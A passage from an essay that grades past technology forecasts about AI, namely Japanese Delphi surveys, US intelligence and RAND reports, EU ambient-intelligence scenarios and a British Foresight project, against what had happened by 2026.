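The 1997 information list repeated 14 topics from the 1992 survey unchanged, and the experts had already moved their forecasts later for 13 of them. Voice typing moved from 2008 to 2011, for example, and autonomous robots from 2012 to 2014. The average shift was 3.4 years, in the roughly five years between the surveys. Only the forecast for summaries moved earlier, from 2010 to 2009. In 1992 a topic counted as realized only when it happened in Japan, while in 1997 it could happen anywhere in the world. That change should have made the dates earlier, so the experts' loss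 of confidence was probably larger than the shift suggests.

The topic on creativity is the only complete failure in the table. It reflected an assumption about mechanism, that researchers would first explain how people create and then apply the explanation to computers. Nobody has produced such an explanation, yet programs now write stories and find new mathematical proofs. The surveys of 1987 to 2001 also had a topic on a "hybrid" artificial intelligence that combines computer chips with living cells. Like the joint survey, the 1997 survey gets a miss for mechanism. It had topics on faster computers but treated them as a separate subject from intelligent machines.

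### How AI dropped off the list

The 1992 survey combined information technology with electronics, but the 1997 survey separated them. Makoto Arisawa, who wrote the 1997 survey's section on software, observed that AI was as important as ever but that its themes "no longer command center stage". The internet and multimedia had taken their place. Of the 100 topics that respondents rated most important, 24 were about information technology, up from 10 in 1992. Topics about networks rose from two to twelve, and those about semiconductors from six to eleven.

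The ranking was reasonable in 1997 and looked right for the next ten years. But the organizers had also named "intelligent agents", programs that act on a user's behalf, as one of three technologies that deserved particular attention. Arisawa noted that no topic on the final list used the term.

The term "artificial intelligence" then almost disappeared from the surveys. *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移* (2025), by the NISTEP researchers 岸本 and 富澤, counts the topics in past surveys that contain "AI" or its Japanese equivalent. There were 14 in the 1992 survey, 10 in 1997, 5 in 2001, 1 in 2005 and none in 2010, two years before a deep network won the ImageNet image recognition contest. The number then rose to 6 in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025.

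A keyword count exaggerates the decline. The count of ten for 1997 includes an AI system for avoiding ship collisions but omits the topics on automatic summaries and voice typing, which did not use the term. The 2010 survey also had topics on things that AI does, such as robots that detect survivors of a disaster. Still, the drop to zero shows that the term meant little to the people who wrote the 2010 list.

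The emotion chip was the last of these topics to be dropped. Its importance rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 64 in 1997 to 59 in 2001 and 49 in 2005. The early surveys also included topics that resemble today's chatbots much more closely, but respondents gave them low ratings. In 1992 they gave 53 to a workstation that does a secretary's job, 49 to an interactive AI that offers hints for new ideas, and 46 to an educational AI with the knowledge of an experienced teacher, compared with an average of 65 for all topics. The AI that offers hints was included again in 1997 and received 46.

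These ratings are the clearest evidence on weight. Japan's experts had thought of the assistant, the tutor and the brainstorming partner, which are among the most common uses of language models today, but rated all three far below the average topic. The surveys therefore get a hit for capability, mainly for the lists of the 1990s, and a miss for weight. The joint survey does better on weight because of its high rating for AI's economic value, though its organizers had already made AI one of only eight areas.

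In 2005, NISTEP supplemented its Delphi survey with studies of fast-growing research areas, studies of social and economic needs, and scenarios for selected fields, according to its summary of the eighth survey (2005). The government wanted material for its next basic plan for science, and a Delphi survey alone did not show what society needed.

According to NISTEP's *Contribution of Science and Technology to Future Society* (2010), the organizers of the 2010 survey began with four national goals: a leading role in science, green growth, healthy aging and a secure life. They numbered the 12 expert panels instead of naming them after fields, and 135 panel members looked for topics that would help solve the problems behind the goals. The report concluded that Japan should concentrate on health and on energy and the environment, with information technology supporting both. Its vision of society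 around 2025 includes health checks built into daily life, a choice of energy sources and better preparation for disasters.

AI probably disappeared from the surveys because the panels shared the low opinion of it that was common at the time. The organizers' new approach of starting from known problems left little room for a general technology that nobody had asked for, but it can't explain much of the disappearance, because the number of AI topics had already fallen from 14 to 1 before they adopted it.

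The 2010 survey is easier to grade because respondents gave two dates for each topic, one for when it would become technically possible somewhere in the world and one for when it would be in use in Japanese society. For a drug that stops cancer from spreading, these were 2023 and 2032. The 1997 topic on self-driving cars would have been much easier to judge with two such dates.

### The official assessments

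In the 2010 survey, the 12 panels also graded the 4,320 topics from the first five surveys. They judged whether each had been fully realized, partly realized or not realized by the end of 2009. About 70 percent had been at least partly realized, and Yokoo takes this as a sign that the results are reliable to a certain extent.

The 70 percent figure does not measure how accurate the experts were about timing. The panels did not compare the forecast year with the actual year, because it is often hard to say exactly when something came about, so a topic due in 1980 that came about in 2005 counts as a success. But the figure also understates the experts' accuracy in one way, since topics not yet due in 2009 counted against them unless they had come about early.

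Most of the 70 percent also comes from partial realization. The Institute for Future Technology, which conducted the surveys for NISTEP, compared the results about 20 years after each survey.

| Survey | Year of assessment | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
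| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The strict rate fell with every survey, from 28 to 10 percent, while the lenient rate ended slightly higher than it began. The topics also changed, with those forecast for the near future falling from 24 percent of the first survey to less than 2 percent of the fifth. From the third survey on, more topics were about widespread use, which depends on society as well as technology, and assessors often graded these as partly realized. The institute's figures do not separate the effects of these changes from any real loss of accuracy by the experts.

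The grade "partly realized" can cover very different levels of progress, as one AI topic shows. In 1992 the experts expected artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process by 2017. The panels judged that it had been partly realized by the end of 2009, and Yokoo lists it among 13 topics that came about more than five years early. No program in 2009 could hold a sensible conversation or solve an unfamiliar problem in words. Programs can now do both, but they do not clearly reproduce the way a brain works, so a careful grader in December 2026 would still call the topic "partly realized".

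Yokoo also names two topics related to AI that the panels marked as not realized, and both need a new grade.

- Programming by voice. The 1977 survey expected it by 1996, and the panels explained its failure by a lack of demand. It is now fully realized, since anyone can tell a coding agent aloud what a program should do and receive a working one. If 2025 counts as the year, the timing error is +29. The panels were probably right that few programmers wanted to dictate code line by line. Demand appeared once people could describe the result in ordinary language.

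- Quick development of large software without errors. The 1992 survey expected it by 2009, and the panels blamed technical difficulty. It is now partly realized. Coding agents write large programs quickly, and proof languages such as Lean can verify that a program meets its specification, but ordinary software still has plenty of errors.

Japan repeated the exercise in 2022 for newer surveys. According to the Institute for Future Technology's annual report for 2022, it covered 1,596 topics: 1,065 from the seventh survey, 384 that appeared only in the sixth, and 147 from the fifth that earlier assessors had marked as not realized. NISTEP published the results as Kurogi and Yokoo's *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T* (2023). Again, about 70 percent of the topics had been realized at least in part.

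The 147 old failures make this figure a little hard to interpret. The rate for the sixth and seventh surveys alone would be about 77 percent if none of them had come about by 2022, and about 67 percent if all of them had. Either way, the newer surveys did about as well as the older ones by this measure.

The procedure was better than in 2010. The assessors first looked for evidence in press releases and news reports, then sent an online questionnaire to NISTEP's network of experts about topics they could not settle objectively, and then had experienced specialists review the verdicts. But their rules allowed "partly realized" for a topic with an unclear definition that had come about to some degree, which rewards vague wording. Verdicts on language topics from earlier in 2022 could also soon be out of date, because ChatGPT came out that November.

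### What a median hides

Yokoo concedes that a Delphi median can hide a minority with better foresight, and gives an example from biology. In the 1997 survey, the experts expected practical technology for cloning livestock from body cells to arrive in 2015. They gave their final answers in December 1996, and two months later scientists in Scotland announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from a body cell. Dolly was seven months old by then, so the breakthrough had already happened when the first questionnaires went out.

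The first survey, in 1971, had predicted that laboratory animals would be cloned from body cells in 2000, much closer to the real date. In the Japanese original of the article (2010), Yokoo warns against reading much into this, because a median of 2000 meant only that about half the experts thought such cloning possible in the long run.

Yokoo and Koshiba report in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that the tenth survey's second round moved the median for only about 20 percent of the topics, mostly to a date two or three years later. It narrowed the range of answers for about half of the topics. This suggests that the second round usually leaves the forecast unchanged but often makes the experts look more united than they were at first.

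In AI, the hidden minority with the best foresight probably gave later dates than the median, unlike the biologists who might have foreseen Dolly. The 1992 experts were mostly too hopeful about AI but often too cautious about the life sciences, where the panels judged that 29 of the 46 topics expected after 2010 had come about at least in part by the end of 2009. The median also excluded anyone who answered "will not be realized". Because the errors ran in opposite directions in the two fields, no single correction, such as moving every date five years earlier, would have improved the surveys as a whole.

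The median also does not explain why the survey missed the mechanism. The 1997 questionnaire asked when a topic would come about, how important it was, which countries led and what the government should do. It did not ask how a machine would come to do the task, so the dates could not show whether an expert believed in learning from data. An expert could express that view only by writing a comment or proposing a new topic. NISTEP printed a list of respondents' proposals in the Japanese edition of 1997 but left it out of the English translation.

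## Reports for US national security planners

American security planners worked on a much smaller scale than Japan's forecasters, who polled thousands of specialists. The planners held workshops or hired a research firm, and they wrote for senior officials who wanted to know what might strengthen or weaken the United States. They gave few dates for individual advances but decided which technologies deserved officials' attention, so their reports are graded here mainly on which technologies they put ahead of AI.

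### A prospectus for 2025

In 1998 Congress set up a panel of defense experts and laymen to study threats and opportunities over the next 25 years. Former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman became its chairs. Its study group soon wrote a paper on technology, and Air & Space Forces Magazine published the two main sections in *Technology and the Future of Warfare* (1999). The group covered devices, from chips to gene therapy, and then ways of combining them, but it gave no probabilities and did not explain how it chose what to include.

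The group discussed AI under complexity theory, the study of how many interacting parts produce complicated behavior. It expected "adaptive agents", programs that imitate people in some limited way, to fetch information from any network and use AI to interpret a question in context. "Any question in any major language may be met by an answer," the group wrote. People would ask their questions aloud, and "universal translators" would be highly accurate. This fairly describes ChatGPT, which could hold a spoken conversation by 2023, two years before the end of the period. The group wrongly feared that only a few people could afford such technology; OpenAI now has over a billion weekly users.

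The group mentioned two ways machines might get there. The first was genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions, keep the best and recombine them. The group thought such software might one day fly airplanes. The second was computers modeled on the brain, which do many things in parallel and which the group thought would probably lead to "more human-like capabilities". The second idea is loosely right, but the group did not suggest that machines would learn from huge collections of text or pictures.

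The prospectus also said that $1,000 bought about a billion computations per second in 1999 and would buy 10 billion billion by 2025. That is a factor of 10^10 in 26 years, or a doubling about every nine months. But the group expected the number of transistors on a chip to double only every 18 months, and only until 2005 or 2010. Doubling every 18 months for all 26 years gives a factor of about 165,000, or 1.6 × 10^14 computations per second for $1,000. A graphics card that cost $1,000 in 2025 does roughly 5 × 10^13 ordinary calculations per second. The published forecast was therefore about 200,000 times too high, while one based on the group's 18-month doubling time would have been about three times too high. The group was right about question-answering machines despite this error.

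It also overestimated progress in biology. It predicted cloned human organs by 2025 and average life spans of at least 85 years in the developed world, and said biotechnology might overtake information technology in economic impact after 2010. None of this happened. Japan's experts of 1992, by contrast, were often too cautious about the life sciences.

The prospectus gets a hit for capability and timing. It gets a partial for mechanism because it linked a new kind of computer to more human-like abilities. It also gets a partial for weight because AI was prominent in what it said about computing, but the group's gravest warnings were about engineered germs.

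### Information technology without AI

The National Intelligence Council, a small center for strategic thinking within the US intelligence agencies, publishes a long-range report called Global Trends every few years. Its analysts spent 15 months on *Global Trends 2015* (2000), holding two workshops and cosponsoring 13 conferences. RAND hosted two of the conferences, both on the information revolution, and another brought together soldiers and scientists to discuss warfare in the far future. Six outside experts commented on the draft, all known for their work on foreign policy, economics or energy, not computing.

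The analysts picked seven drivers of world events, one of which was science and technology. They reported that most experts considered the information revolution the biggest global change since the Industrial Revolution, and they meant a revolution in communication. They expected cheap internet access through handheld devices and large numbers of low-orbit satellites. The devices arrived by 2015 and the satellites a few years later. They wrongly expected Beijing to find it much harder to control what people read. They made five specific forecasts for biotechnology, including genetic profiling and custom drugs, but didn't mention AI in either the overview or the pages on science and technology. The report gets a miss for capability, mechanism and weight.

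The analysts were frank about their limits. They noted that few people in 1985 had predicted the impact of information technology, and called what they did not know about the coming revolution "staggering". They also conceded that their previous report had not foreseen the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98.

The council had help from RAND on technology. *The Global Technology Revolution* (Anton, Silberglitt and Schneider, 2001) looked ahead to 2015 in biotechnology, nanotechnology and new materials, and considered information technology mainly where it met those three fields. That choice of fields made AI unlikely to emerge as the most important technology, whatever the three researchers thought of it. The report also allowed for "wild cards", technologies that probably would not be widely available by 2015 but would matter a great deal if they were, such as materials that assemble themselves.

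The National Intelligence Council kept much the same view of technology in *Mapping the Global Future*, its December 2004 report on the world to 2020. Its analysts had held conferences on five continents and were mostly interested in the rise of China and India. In their summary, they described the next revolution in high technology as a convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and materials.

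### RAND's 56 applications

RAND updated its study between June 2004 and August 2005 and published the result as *The Global Technology Revolution 2020* (2006). This time, RAND's specialists read scientific journals and magazines and judged each trend by its laboratory progress, funding and likely effects. RAND's regional experts then advised on which applications would matter in which parts of the world. The team called the results "foresights" and insisted they were not forecasts. But it also rated 56 applications for technical feasibility by 2020, on a five-step scale from highly unlikely to highly feasible, and those ratings can be graded.

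From the 56, RAND's team chose the 16 that seemed most likely to be widely sold, be in demand and affect several sectors of society. These were cheap solar energy, rural wireless, devices for getting information anywhere, genetically modified crops, rapid biological tests, water filters, targeted drugs, cheap self-sufficient housing, green manufacturing, radio tags on goods and people, hybrid vehicles, pervasive sensors, tissue engineering, better diagnosis and surgery, wearable computers, and quantum cryptography. The list did not include AI, but it was respectable, since about half of the 16 had clearly arrived by 2020.

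Parts of AI appear in several places lower down. The team rated hands-free computer interfaces, hospital robots and military robots "uncertain". It put translation and natural-language interfaces in a chart of what fast growth in information technology might bring. It rated a "robotic scientist" unlikely and a "proxy-bot" highly unlikely.

The rating of the robotic scientist was correct for 2020, when no one could buy a machine that did research. The team was much less accurate in judging, in the same table, that the machine would have only a niche market and would affect just one of the 12 sectors considered. It thought that solar energy would affect ten sectors, modified crops eight and the internet seven. These counts mattered because breadth was one of the criteria for the top 16. Self-sufficient housing made the list, even though the team thought it technically unlikely by 2020, because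 the team expected it to have a large market and affect six sectors. The team considered the robotic scientist only as a piece of laboratory equipment, and not as a general machine for reasoning, which would have affected nearly all 12 sectors.

RAND's specialists also expected growth in the two things deep learning would need, computing power and data. They rated it highly feasible that computer performance would keep growing exponentially until 2020. In the "Data, Data Everywhere" section of an appendix on information technology, Elaine Newton and Shari Lawrence Pfleeger expected a dramatic increase in data about people. They wrote about the threat to privacy and the difficulty of storing and searching it all, but not about machines that could learn from it. The study gets a miss for mechanism and weight, a partial for capability, and a hit for timing, although that rests on very few ratings.

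RAND's misjudgment of China should have concerned its sponsor more than any of these. Its team compared 29 countries and placed China in the second rank, judging that it could acquire 12 of the 16 applications by 2020. The four it thought beyond China's reach included pervasive sensors, wearable computers and devices for getting information anywhere, but by 2020 China was a leading maker of all three.

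### Six technologies out of 102

The National Intelligence Council's next study of technology, *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008), was narrower. The council hired SRI Consulting Business Intelligence to find six civil technologies that could change US power by 2025. A technology counted as disruptive if it could noticeably raise or lower the country's geopolitical, military or economic strength or its social cohesion, even briefly.

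The firm's own analysts, in California and England, chose the technologies. They collected ideas through a wiki and a workshop, grouped them, and described each technology and the disruption it might cause. Then they screened the 102 candidates against the council's criteria and picked the six most critical. They named only those six, so readers can't tell whether AI was among the 96 rejected candidates or was never proposed.

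| Technology | What the analysts thought it might do by 2025 | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biogerontechnology (slowing aging) | Postpone the diseases of old age | No approved drug slows human aging |
| Energy storage | Start a shift away from fossil fuels | Cheap batteries have made electric cars common |
| Biofuels and chemicals from plants | Reduce dependence on foreign oil | In use, but a small share of fuel |
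| Clean coal | Make coal acceptable and hurt oil exporters | Very few power plants capture their carbon |
| Service robotics | Put robots in homes, elder care and armies | Robot vacuum cleaners and military drones are common |
| The Internet of Things | Connect everyday objects, even food packages | Billions of connected devices, but few food packages |

Only energy storage has arguably mattered as much as AI, and clean coal and anti-aging drugs clearly have not. The study therefore gets a miss for weight.

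Three of the six technologies concern energy, probably because the price of oil passed $100 a barrel for the first time in early 2008. Even on energy the choice was poor. The list omits shale drilling, the main reason the United States came to need much less foreign oil. It also omits solar power, which RAND's team had put among its top applications two years earlier. In one of the coal scenarios, coal supplies nearly two-thirds of US electricity by 2025, while solar and wind together supply no more than 10 percent. Coal's actual share was under a fifth, about the same as solar and wind combined.

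### AI as a part for robots

The 2008 study discusses AI mostly in its five pages on service robots, which work outside factories. The analysts thought that many of the building blocks for disruptive robots, such as sensors, motors, power supplies and software platforms, would be ready by 2025. But they called AI "the key barrier" and thought truly intelligent robots were unlikely to emerge by then. They also thought that robots would probably not transform geopolitics without "a massive advance in AI technologies".

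The analysts came close to the right conclusion when they recognized that an advance in AI could make robots matter to geopolitics, but they did not explore how else it might matter. The advance came, and since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, largely to slow Chinese work on AI. The analysts had expected the rivalry to be with Japan and South Korea, and urged American researchers to press ahead with AI and human-robot interaction to avoid falling behind. Washington Technology passed this advice on to federal contractors in *Robotic tech is potential wild card in U.S. security* (2008).

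The table grades seven of the forecasts that the chapter makes outside its scenarios.

| Forecast | Date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of nonindustrial robots could reach $15 billion | 2015 | Roughly half that | Wrong |
| Truly intelligent robots are unlikely | 2025 | Most robots still do one kind of job | Right |
| Terrorists could use unmanned vehicles | 2025 | Islamic State dropped grenades from small drones by 2017 | Right |
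| Armies use unmanned systems with much more autonomy | 2025 | Some drones in Ukraine can follow a target by themselves | Right |
| Human augmentation greatly improves soldiers' performance | 2025 | Armies have tested powered suits but rarely use them | Wrong |
| Robots could help care for the elderly, above all in Japan and South Korea | 2025 | Some care homes use them, but people do nearly all the work | Partly right |
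| Chinese companies compete effectively in home robots | 2025 | They dominate robot vacuum cleaners | Right |

Four of the seven forecasts were right and one was partly right. That is a good result for forecasts looking up to 17 years ahead, though three are easier to defend because they use the word "could". The study also got the timing right, and the chapter has held up well as a forecast about robots.

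The analysts also wrote four scenarios by combining slow or fast technical progress with weak or strong interest from governments and investors.

- In "Niche Products", both are poor. AI research becomes "nebulous", and Chinese competition forces iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, to sell its home robot business in 2015.
- In "Quasi-Autonomy", AI improves slowly, but simple home robots sell well and most cars help their drivers.
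- In "Lost Patience", AI improves a great deal, but too late for the robot makers, and companies put the advances into vehicles and consumer electronics instead.
- In "Autonomous World", both go well. By 2020 a simple leisure robot can tidy up and guard the house, driverless vehicles become commonplace, and machines start to replace skilled manual workers.

"Quasi-Autonomy" best describes the homes and cars of 2025. "Autonomous World" was much too optimistic about cars. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 driverless taxis that might hit chains and gates, according to The Robot Report (2026). The story about iRobot came true about ten years late. The company filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, with a plan to transfer ownership to the Chinese firm that built its robots.

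In all four scenarios, AI matters only as a part of other products. Even in "Lost Patience", where it spreads beyond robots, it goes into cars and gadgets, and nobody asks a computer to write a program or draft a letter. That assumption was wrong. AI first became important as software that people use directly, and robot makers then adopted it. Google DeepMind based Gemini Robotics, introduced in March 2025, on its general model Gemini 2.0 and added physical actions as a new kind of output, according to The Robot Report. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, expects language models to turn service robotics "inside out", for example by making robots easier to operate.

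The analysts also listed ten signposts that would show whether service robotics was taking off. One was "toy becomes tool", the point at which a toy robot could do something useful at home, such as fetching an object. Others were government funding, technical standards and the first Chinese robots for the home. None concerned training data or machine learning, though speech recognition and translation already relied on learning from data by 2008. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* puts the availability of good training data first among the factors that will decide how fast AI improves robots.

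The chapter on the Internet of Things has a better signpost, the last of six, which is progress in software that acts on behalf of people and in software that makes sense of information from many sensors. The first kind of software is a reasonable description of an AI agent. For this and for driverless vehicles, the study gets a partial for capability. It gets a miss for mechanism because the analysts treated AI as a gap that research would or would not fill, and did not say how.

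### Robots and low-paid work

The National Intelligence Council had ordered the study to support its own *Global Trends 2025*, the fourth report in the series, which appeared in November 2008. *Global Trends 2025* adopted the study's material on the Internet of Things and robots, and covered jobs in more detail. According to Computerworld, its analysts expected robots to be able to take over low-skilled work by 2025. Robots could help care for the elderly, but they could also disrupt the market for unskilled labor and change immigration by doing some of the jobs that migrants did. The analysts also described a wearable robot that makes its user stronger, and devices that improve sight, hearing and memory.

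Computerworld's reporter imagined a machine at a restaurant counter asking customers whether they wanted fries. By 2025 some American chains did use software to take spoken orders at the drive-through, but people still cooked the food and packed the bags. The council's analysts had assumed that low-paid jobs would be easy for machines. But AI made its fastest progress in desk work, such as programming and translation, and robots still struggle with the cleaning, lifting and cooking that the analysts expected them to take over. An official who relied on the report would have prepared to help cleaners and cooks rather than programmers and translators.

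### December 2012

The council published *Global Trends 2030* in December 2012, about two months after a deep network won the ImageNet contest. The council's analysts had discussed a draft with people in nearly 20 countries. The report listed new technology as one of six "game-changers" and divided it into four groups: information, automation and manufacturing, resources, and health. AI was neither one of the groups nor one of the main technologies within them.

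The analysts came closer than their predecessors to describing the mechanism behind AI's progress. They announced an era of "big data" in which processing and storage would cost almost nothing. These conditions produced the ImageNet winner, which learned from 1.2 million labeled photographs on two cheap graphics cards. But the analysts wrote about social media, computer security, better-run cities and the fear of a surveillance state. When they discussed work, they focused mainly on robots and 3D printing, and they grouped driverless cars under automation.

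Few people outside computer vision noticed the contest at the time, so it would be unfair to fault the report for missing it. Leaving out conversation with machines is harder to excuse, because in 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and Apple put Siri on its phones. The report gets a partial for capability, mechanism and weight. Its timing can't be graded yet because its period runs to 2030.

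AlphaGo and neural machine translation both arrived within four years of the report, and ChatGPT within ten, eight years before the end of the period it covered. The National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends 2040* in 2021, almost a year after GPT-3 came out. *Global Trends 2040* finally listed AI as a separate technology, alongside robotics, the Internet of Things and five others.

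## European Union scenarios and British government foresight

Unlike the National Intelligence Council, which mostly asked how technology would affect countries, the European Union's advisers on computing asked in 2000 how it would affect an ordinary day. Their committee, the Information Society Technologies Advisory Group (ISTAG), had urged Europe in 1999 to create "ambient intelligence," meaning computers inside clothes, furniture, cars and rooms that recognize people and respond to speech and gestures. The European Commission put the idea into its research programs for 2000 and 2001, and ISTAG then ordered scenarios to work out what it would involve.

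The European Commission's foresight institute in Seville wrote the scenarios with 35 experts, who met at two workshops. In *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010*, Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues (2001) told four short stories about people living with ambient intelligence. They insisted, as scenario writers usually do, that the stories were not predictions, but they also expected the products to reach the market around 2010, which a grader can check.

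### Four stories about 2010

- Maria flies to East Asia to give a sales pitch. A device on her wrist deals with immigration and unlocks her rented car, and her hotel room adjusts its lights and temperature to suit her. A software agent adapts her presentation to local tastes.
- Dimitrios drinks coffee with his boss while a device in his clothes answers his calls.
- Carmen asks aloud for a lift to work, and a system finds a driver going her way. Her fridge tells her which ingredients she lacks for a cake. The city automatically lowers the top speed of every car when the air gets bad.
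- Annette and Solomon belong to a study group that meets in a talking room. The room asks Annette about her homework, suggests what she should work on, and projects 3D pictures while she presents her results. It plans the day with a human mentor.

Ducatel and colleagues thought the first two stories could come true fairly early. Carmen's would take longer because a city would have to install sensors and rebuild its traffic systems, and the talking room was probably the furthest off.

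Much of Carmen's day came sooner than forecast, because smartphones did what the city's own systems do in the scenario. By about 2014, people in many cities could use their phones to find a shared ride, get directions that accounted for traffic jams, and collect shopping from a locker. But no city slows every car by remote control. Conversational tutors arrived in 2023 as software on ordinary screens, without the room described in the scenarios.

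### A device that answers for its owner

The story of Dimitrios is the closest to later AI. He is 32, works for a food company and has a device called the D-Me, for "Digital Me". He programmed it a little at the start and meant to keep it up to date but never did. It has learned about him by recording two years of his life. During his coffee break it answers several unimportant calls in the callers' own languages, with a good copy of his voice and accent. When his wife rings, it analyses her tone and subject and what he is doing, and tries to postpone the call. It then classifies the call as urgent and alerts him.

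Meanwhile, the D-Me picks up a request from the device of an elderly man who is in a nearby metro station and has left his medicine at home. Dimitrios takes the same drugs. His D-Me sends the man a list of nearby pharmacies and alternative drugs, but does not reveal Dimitrios's name or offer his help. His wife's emergency turns out to be their son's homework on everyday life in Egypt. The D-Me finds an Egyptian girl of the same age, and ten minutes later the two children are talking by video with live translation.

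The table grades six parts of the story, with 2010 as the forecast year for all of them.

| Part of the story | What happened by the end of 2026 | Grade | Timing error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live translation of a video call with a child in Egypt | Skype added spoken Arabic in 2016 | Full | +6 |
| Answering calls in the owner's voice | Truecaller, a Swedish company, introduced it in 2024 | Full | +14 |
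| Judging whether a call is urgent | Phones ask callers for a reason and block spam, but the owner usually decides | Partial | At least +16 |
| Learning from everything the owner does | Assistants remember past conversations, but few people record their whole day | Partial | At least +16 |
| Sharing medical advice with a stranger's device nearby | No | None | At least +16 |
| Public screens make mobile phones unnecessary | No | None | At least +16 |

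The strict realization rate is 33 percent and the lenient rate is 67 percent, though dividing the story up differently would change both. The median timing error is at least 16 years.

In an annex, Ducatel and colleagues gave good reasons to expect a delay. They did not expect devices to capture everyday speech reliably by 2010, because of background noise, differences between voices and poor models of spoken language. They also thought that a machine able to negotiate and draw conclusions for its owner would need substantial further progress. The annex was right, but the main text called the story "nearer term", and it was the story that outsiders heard about. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, retold it in a notice titled *Scenarios for the future set to stimulate interest in FP6*, which also reported that an advisory service was publicizing the scenarios to British organizations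 that wanted EU research money.

The experts were better at foreseeing the social problems. Dimitrios's wife hates the D-Me and suspects him of leading parallel lives. The annex warns of false identities, hackers, and criminals using such devices to organize. Since 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission has warned about scammers who clone a voice to impersonate a relative in trouble.

### What ISTAG thought it would take

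The scenario team named five technical requirements: hardware too small to notice, mobile and fixed networks that work as one, huge numbers of devices that cooperate automatically, interfaces that feel natural, and security. The networks came roughly on time; the first public 4G services opened in Stockholm and Oslo in December 2009. Cooperation between devices took much longer. The experts thought common platforms would have to emerge around 2003 or 2004, but the big makers of smart home devices did not release their shared standard, Matter, until 2022.

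AI came under the fourth requirement. Ducatel and colleagues wrote that the key issue would be moving from systems built for one narrow subject to systems that work across subjects "to very general levels". This describes well what language models later achieved. But the experts expected techniques for dialogue and negotiation to spread gradually, and gave as their example "fuzzy matching", which finds approximate matches between pieces of data.

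They also expected the D-Me to learn mainly from one man's life. People speak roughly 16,000 words a day, so in two years it would have heard Dimitrios say around 12 million. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 20,000 times as much text, written by millions of people. Modern assistants learn general language first and pick up a few facts about their owner afterward. The D-Mes in the story pool some data, but they use it to match people with shared interests.

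Several smaller guesses were good. Maria's wrist device gets most of its computing power from the network, as phones do today when they use a large language model. The team expected advertising to pay for some services and large communities of users to supply information for free. In an annex, a common language for software agents, introduced in 2004, sets off a start-up boom that the United States wins because it has better agent technology and more risk capital. In November 2024, Anthropic published a widely used standard for connecting AI models to other software, and American companies led the boom in agents that followed.

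The team's biggest mistake was to assume, in all four stories, that intelligence would be spread through people's surroundings. Most of it went into the phone instead, a device that Dimitrios's colleagues have stopped carrying in his story. The closest product to the original idea is probably Amazon's Echo, a speaker that answers questions aloud, which went on sale in 2014.

ISTAG's scenarios get a hit for capability because they described machines that converse, translate, teach and act for their owners. They get a partial for timing because much of what Maria and Carmen do became possible within about five years of 2010, but the conversations with machines came at least 13 years late. They get a generous partial for mechanism because they described a device that learns from data. They also get a partial for weight because AI was prominent but was only part of one of the five requirements.

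The scenarios mattered because ambient intelligence became a guiding idea for computing research in the EU's 2002 to 2006 program, which had about €3.6 billion for information technology. ISTAG still called it a stable, if evolving, vision in a later report meant to help plan the rest of that program and the next one. About ten years after the exercise, Burgelman, who had helped compile the scenarios, remembered it as one of the biggest thrills of his career. By his account, European policymakers had wanted their own vision that went beyond the American emphasis on infrastructure. Yet the Maria and Carmen scenarios depend on a great deal of new infrastructure, and the experts could not find a convincing way to pay for the fast networks.

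Another team later wrote four "dark scenarios" about what could go wrong with ambient intelligence. They tested the drafts by asking whether each technology was probable and whether the press had reported similar events (Wright, 2010, *Safeguards in a World of Ambient Intelligence*). The first test would have exposed the conflict between the story of Dimitrios and its annex.

### Britain brings brain scientists and engineers together

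The British government started from the science with Cognitive Systems, the first project in the new format that followed a review of its Foresight program. The project ran from April 2002 to November 2003. Its organizers defined a cognitive system as a natural or artificial system that processes information, for example to perceive, learn, reason or communicate. According to Foresight's *Cognitive systems*, the project's aims included a vision for the next 10 to 20 years of both brain science and computing.

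Leading researchers wrote 11 reviews of the state of the science, four on computing and seven on the brain. Other scientists checked the reviews, and a science writer rewrote them in plain language so that researchers in each field could understand the other's. Workshops then proposed four "grand challenges" for joint research: how to manage a lifetime of digital memories, how animals and robots know where they are, what role rhythms play in the brain, and how the brain can inspire approaches to speech and language. A conference backed three of the four. Foresight (2004) counted 352 experts and other interested people at the events and put the cost at £355,000, against a budget of £250,000.

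The project's director, Taylor, summed up its message in an overview, *Where brains meet technology*. Taylor wrote that computers could recognize speech with proper training, but that the family dog was better at understanding the words. Faster computers alone would not close this gap. Engineers also needed to learn how brains perceive, remember and control action, and might then build "brain-style" computers. Taylor blamed earlier disappointments in AI on oversimplified ideas about how the brain works.

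The project's review of vision and hearing, by contrast, suggested that engineers were doing quite well without biology. Tarassenko and Denham (2006), in the book chapter version of *Sensory processing*, concentrated on the ordinary engineering approach, which builds mathematical models without trying to imitate the brain. They found that this approach had worked for recognizing objects, tracking movement and transcribing continuous speech from any speaker, though it still could not match natural senses.

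The organizers covered learning in two reviews, one on learning and memory in the brain and the other on memory, reasoning and learning in computers. None of the 11 reviews had neural networks as its main subject, judging by the chapter titles in *Cognitive systems* (Morris, Tarassenko and Kenward, 2005), the book that came out of the project. The project had the expertise for such a review. Tarassenko had written a guide to the practical uses of neural networks, and David Willshaw, who reviewed how nervous systems organize themselves, had helped to design an early network in 1969.

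Pessimism about computers persisted after the project ended. At a follow-up dinner in February 2005, 40 people, mostly senior computer scientists and neuroscientists, discussed how brains and computers differ. The summary in BCS (2005), from Britain's professional society for computing, describes cognition as something computers "don't really do at all".

### How near the project came to deep learning

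The best forecasts are in *Applications and Impact* (Sharpe, 2003), a report that the project commissioned from Bill Sharpe of the Appliance Studio, a technology company in Bristol. Sharpe wrote it quickly, with little help from specialists, and called it a personal view.

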